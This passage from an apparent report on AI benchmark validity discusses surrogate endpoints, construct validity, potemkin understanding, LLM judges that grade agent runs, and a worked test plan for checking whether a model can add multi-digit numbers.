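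Formal qualification has been slow. The SABRE project began in 2013 and submitted its first formal letter to the FDA in 2018, but the decision came only in December 2025. Doctors had routinely measured bone density since the 1980s, and the trials SABRE needed had already taken place. The Institute for Progress reports that gathering the data took more effort than the science, and that the project had only about $2 million over more than a decade. Bone density is still the only surrogate endpoint that has qualified under the programme. The FDA also publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, mostly through negotiation with individual companies, but the table does not show how strong the evidence is for each.

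A benchmark score could also have a stated context of use, which would name the models, the kind of change, the problems and the decision it covers. For example, a developer might use a five-point gain on an algebra test to choose between training runs that start from the same open model and reward final answers. This context of use would not cover prompt edits, geometry problems, or the decision to release a model to hospitals. By the FDA's grades, benchmark scores are at best candidate surrogates for soundness, because nobody has collected the data across many changes needed to validate them.

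Developers could also borrow the idea of accelerated approval by adopting a training method based on its score, setting a date for checking soundness, and withdrawing the claim if the check failed or never happened. The check would have to be much faster than SABRE, because a newer model may replace the old one within months. Such a check is feasible in principle, since a laboratory already has the records of its own training runs.

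### Exams that work for people

Many benchmarks use questions from human exams, which seem to come with a validation record of their own. Mathematics teachers have good reason to believe that a student who passes a well-designed algebra exam can do algebra. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this reason may not apply to models:

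1. A person understands a concept if their interpretation of it is right in every case. An interpretation is a function $f$ that classifies each relevant example, such as each poem, as an instance of the concept or not. The correct interpretation is $f^*$.
2. Nobody can test every case, but people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
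3. An examiner can therefore choose a small *keystone* set of questions, $S$, that nobody with one of these misunderstandings would answer entirely correctly. A person who gets them all right has understood the concept.
4. The same inference works for models only if they misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.
5. Models also misunderstand concepts in other ways, so passing an exam written for people does not show that a model understands the subject.

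They call the resulting condition *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A model has it when

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } S, \quad \text{but} \quad f \neq f^*$$

For example, a child who forgets to carry gets 75 for 47 + 38 and makes the same mistake on every sum that needs a carry, so a few such sums expose the problem. A network that adds by overlapping rules of thumb might fail only on scattered sums that no teacher would think to test.

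Premise 4 is slightly stronger than the argument requires. A keystone set works for models as long as any misunderstanding they actually have would make them fail it. An examiner who knew how models tend to go wrong could, in principle, write an exam that was valid for them.

To support premise 5, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using definitions as the keystones. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

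When a model had defined a concept correctly, its failure rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The researchers doubled the classification figure to make 1 equivalent to guessing, so the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three figures, but the paper describes rescaling only the classification results. If only those were rescaled, the models got about 40% of the generation and editing tasks wrong.

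The post's other criticisms are stronger. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a definition is a doubtful keystone even for people. The researchers didn't give people the same tasks, so they can't show that the models' mistakes are ones people wouldn't make. They did try a more demanding keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but models that met it were only modestly more likely to succeed on further questions.

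The missing comparison with people weakens the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't, but it doesn't make the benchmarks better evidence of understanding. If people can also recite a definition without being able to use it, then definitions are a poor test of people too. The failures suggest that models can use largely separate computations to produce a definition and to apply it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku explained carrying but added by another method.

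In a further test, models generated an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it was one. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time overall, with a rate of 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models, but the argument still applies to any model whose mistakes we cannot predict.

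Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score predicts performance on similar questions. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. They object to inferring from a model's exam score everything that a pass would imply about a human.

### What benchmark designers check

This is a problem of *construct validity*, psychologists' term for how well a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters*, with the help of 29 experts. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested concepts. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.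 These percentages are approximate because usually only one expert assessed each paper, and when two did, they agreed only moderately.

In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, although leaked questions have probably raised scores. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A model could set up a problem correctly and still lose the mark by multiplying wrongly. The reviewers suggest letting models submit an expression for the scoring program to evaluate, which would remove that source of error.

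The same score can therefore be valid for one claim and invalid for another. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, build a framework on this point. They ask whether a claim is about a *criterion*, which one can measure directly, or a *construct*, such as reasoning, which one can't. They then consider five kinds of validity:

- content: whether the items cover the subject
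- criterion: whether the score predicts another measure that people already trust
- construct: whether it reflects the intended ability and not something else
- external: whether the result holds in other settings
- consequential: whether using the score leads to good or bad outcomes

They apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim that a model can answer such questions needs mainly content and external validity. A claim that it can answer scientific questions in general also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results on those questions, such as a comparison with results on real graduate exams. A claim about general reasoning needs all five kinds of validity, including evidence that the score reflects reasoning rather than knowledge or memory.

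That last requirement looks hard to meet. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree more with each other than with a knowledge benchmark. In general they did not. For a subset of benchmarks covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

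This is a problem for Freiesleben's proposal to define reasoning by its relations to other abilities, because one of the relations he would need is missing. But the models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability. Reasoning and knowledge might vary separately among models of similar strength, which are usually the ones a buyer has to choose between.

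### A ladder of claims

The table below combines these ideas with the earlier evidence on soundness. It is a proposal that no standards body has adopted. The claims get harder to support further down the table, and a benchmark score by itself supports only the first.

| Claim about a model | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It answers similar questions about as well | Fresh, unleaked items from the same source, with a margin of error | Any other kind of question |
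| It still answers correctly when the questions change | Items altered so that known shortcuts give wrong answers | How it gets the answers |
| Its written derivations are valid | A check of every step, by experts or a proof checker | Whether it computed the answer that way |
| It uses a particular internal mechanism | Changes to the activations, and predictions of new failures | Other mechanisms that also affect the answer |
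| Its reasoning will stay sound after further training | Repeated checks across many training runs of the same kind | New kinds of training |

**Similar questions.** The developer from the start of this report, whose model scored 80% on 500 mathematics problems, can claim an accuracy of about 76% to 84% on similar problems, provided none of the 500 leaked into the training data. This claim is modest but useful. Most benchmark papers don't report a margin of error.

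**Altered questions.** Edits that change the correct answer are more informative than edits that preserve it. The program that always answers "not prime" is still right when a question about 391 is reworded, but it fails when 391 becomes 389, which is prime. A fall in accuracy may reflect unsound reasoning, or the altered questions may be harder. Testing people, or a program with a known method, on both versions would help distinguish these explanations.

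In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify a formal proof line by line, so nobody needs to trust the model or a human judge. If the checker accepts the proof and the formal statement matches the original question, the written argument is valid. A benchmark that counts accepted proofs therefore measures the validity of written derivations directly.

An accepted proof is weak evidence about how the model found it. The model might have planned the argument, recalled it from its training data, or produced thousands of attempts until one passed. Which of these happened matters for predicting how the model will handle the next theorem, but not for knowing whether this one is true.

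A claim about **internal mechanisms** needs the activation experiments described earlier, but the tools for them are not yet dependable enough to serve as a reference standard. An analyst assessing this claim can skip the row on written derivations, since a model may answer immediately without writing one.

**Further training.** Evidence about the present model, however detailed, can't establish a claim about how future training will change it. Establishing one would require a collection of training runs of a kind that does not yet exist. Until such a collection exists, the safest course is to treat the earlier claims as no longer supported whenever the model's weights change, and to test them again.

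### What process scores add

Few subjects have proof checkers, so evaluators increasingly use language models to grade how an AI system went about a task. Such a *process score* is useful only if it adds information beyond the result. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it does, using 1,255 runs in which AI agents had to write a test to detect a known software bug.

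After each run, the evaluator could see whether the agent's test ran and whether it failed on the faulty program, as it should. A stricter hidden check also required the test to pass once the developers' real fix was in place and to keep failing after an unrelated change to the program. Of the 722 runs that looked successful to the evaluator, only 208 (29%) passed the hidden check.

Language models of different sizes then graded the record of each run without seeing the fix or the results of either check. The question was how much their grades improved predictions of the hidden result:

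$$\text{added value} = \text{AUC}(\text{visible result, cost, process score}) - \text{AUC}(\text{visible result, cost})$$

AUC is the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen good run above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting from the run's visible result and cost gave an AUC of 0.826. Adding grades from a 32-billion-parameter judge raised this to 0.876. Four smaller judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, added at most 0.023, which could be chance.

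Yan and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that simple counts, such as how many files the agent read, could replace most of what the large judge adds. Adding the counts to the visible result and cost raised the AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827. Adding both the counts and the judge raised it to 0.847, which was lower than with the judge alone. The counts seem to have made the predictions less stable without capturing what the judge added.

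The judge was most useful for the 722 runs that looked successful, where the visible result was least informative. Among these runs, 42% of those with above-median grades passed the hidden check, compared with 17% of the rest. Telling the judge the visible result raised the AUC of its grades alone from 0.728 to 0.831, but much of that gain came from the judge repeating the result in its grades. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by not telling their judges whether a solution was correct.

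Two software projects supplied 91% of the runs that passed, so these results have a narrow base. The hidden check measured the quality of the finished test, not the soundness of the reasoning behind it. The study therefore supports using a capable judge to decide which results to examine more closely, but not treating the judge's grade as a measurement of internal reasoning.

### A worked case: adding numbers

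A high score on a mathematics benchmark would be poor evidence for the claim that a model adds numbers by a general method. Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME, a competition that bans calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so success on its problems does not predict success with larger numbers.

The claim first needs a context of use. Let it be that one version of the model, without a calculator or code, can add any two whole numbers of up to 20 digits by a method that works across that range. The model may write out its steps. The method need not be the one schools teach. These tests, proposed here, would support the claim:

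1. **Random sums of every length.** A program can generate and mark them cheaply. If the model makes no errors in $n$ random sums, its true error rate is probably below about $3/n$, so 3,000 correct answers at each length would put the rate below 0.1%.
2. **Sums that random sampling would miss.** A carry passes straight through a column whose digits add up to nine. The chance that a carry starts in the last column of a random sum and passes through the next ten is about one in 22 billion, so the tester has to construct such sums. A good pair is 4,444,444,444 + 5,555,555,555, which is 9,999,999,999, and the same sum with the first number raised by one, which is 10,000,000,000. A change to one digit of the question changes every digit of the answer.
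3. **The same sums in other forms**, such as words, tables and computer code, if the claim is meant to cover them.
4. **Changes to the written steps.** If the model writes out its carries, the tester alters one and lets the model continue. The later digits should change to match.
5. **Changes to the activations.** Suppose an analyst thinks that certain components represent a carry from the units to the tens. Switching them on during 23 + 45 should change the answer from 68 to 78, and switching them off during 27 + 45 should change it from 72 to 62. The proposed mechanism should also reproduce the model's mistakes.

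The first two tests already provide strong evidence. There are about $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so the model cannot have memorised the answers, and it has almost no chance of guessing one. As Levesque argued, something that reliably adds such numbers must be doing some form of addition. A score can therefore support a claim about method if the range of possible questions is vast and the answers are hard to guess. Most benchmarks meet neither condition. The last two tests are needed only to establish which method the model uses.

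A single wrong answer would not refute the claim, since it might be a slip. If the model slips on each digit independently with probability $\epsilon$, its accuracy on $n$-digit sums is roughly

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 99% for ten digits and 98% for twenty. Such a gradual decline is compatible with a general method and occasional slips, but a drop from 98% at 15 digits to 40% at 16 is not. The claim fails if errors cluster in one kind of sum, such as those with long carries, and the same errors occur on new sums of that kind. The tester should choose the kinds of sum and the acceptable error rates in advance, because someone can always find a cluster afterwards in a large set of results.

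If the model passed the first three tests but failed the fifth, the analyst's account of the mechanism would be wrong. The broader claim could still be true, because the model might add by a different general method.

The claim should also lapse if the developer trains the model further, compresses its weights to make it cheaper to run, or changes how it splits numbers into pieces of text. It would not extend to decimals or to 30-digit numbers without new tests. The first two tests are quick enough to repeat after every update, with new numbers each time in case the earlier questions have leaked. The analysis of activations takes far longer, so a developer would probably repeat it only after major changes.

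### Whether only performance matters

An accountant who uses the model may care only that the sums are right. Salaudeen and colleagues have some sympathy for this view. They allow that if accuracy on olympiad problems reliably predicts accuracy on textbook linear algebra, the olympiad score may be valid for making that prediction, even if nobody can say what ability it measures.

An example from medicine partly supports the accountant's view. Doctors had good reason to prescribe interferon gamma even though its mechanism was unclear, because investigators had directly counted patients' infections. Likewise, an account of a model's mechanism is optional when the true endpoint is its performance on the actual job and someone has measured that performance. It is also optional when users can easily check each answer, as with a sum or a formal proof.

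The argument is much weaker when people use a score to predict performance that nobody has measured. For example, a user could not tell from the scores of the system with eight divisibility tricks that it fails at 529. Developers choosing training methods have a similar problem, because they need to know how a method will affect later models. Hospitals do too, because their patients will differ from the cases in any benchmark and their doctors may not discover a wrong diagnosis for months.

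Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a model makes a dangerous error less than once in a million cases would take about three million cases without one. Few organisations can run and mark that many realistic tests. Evidence about the model's mechanism could reduce the number needed by showing which cases are likely to cause errors, but only if that evidence is reliable, and for frontier models it mostly isn't yet. A hospital that can't get either kind of evidence would do better to have a doctor check the model's answers than to rely on a claim that the model reasons soundly.
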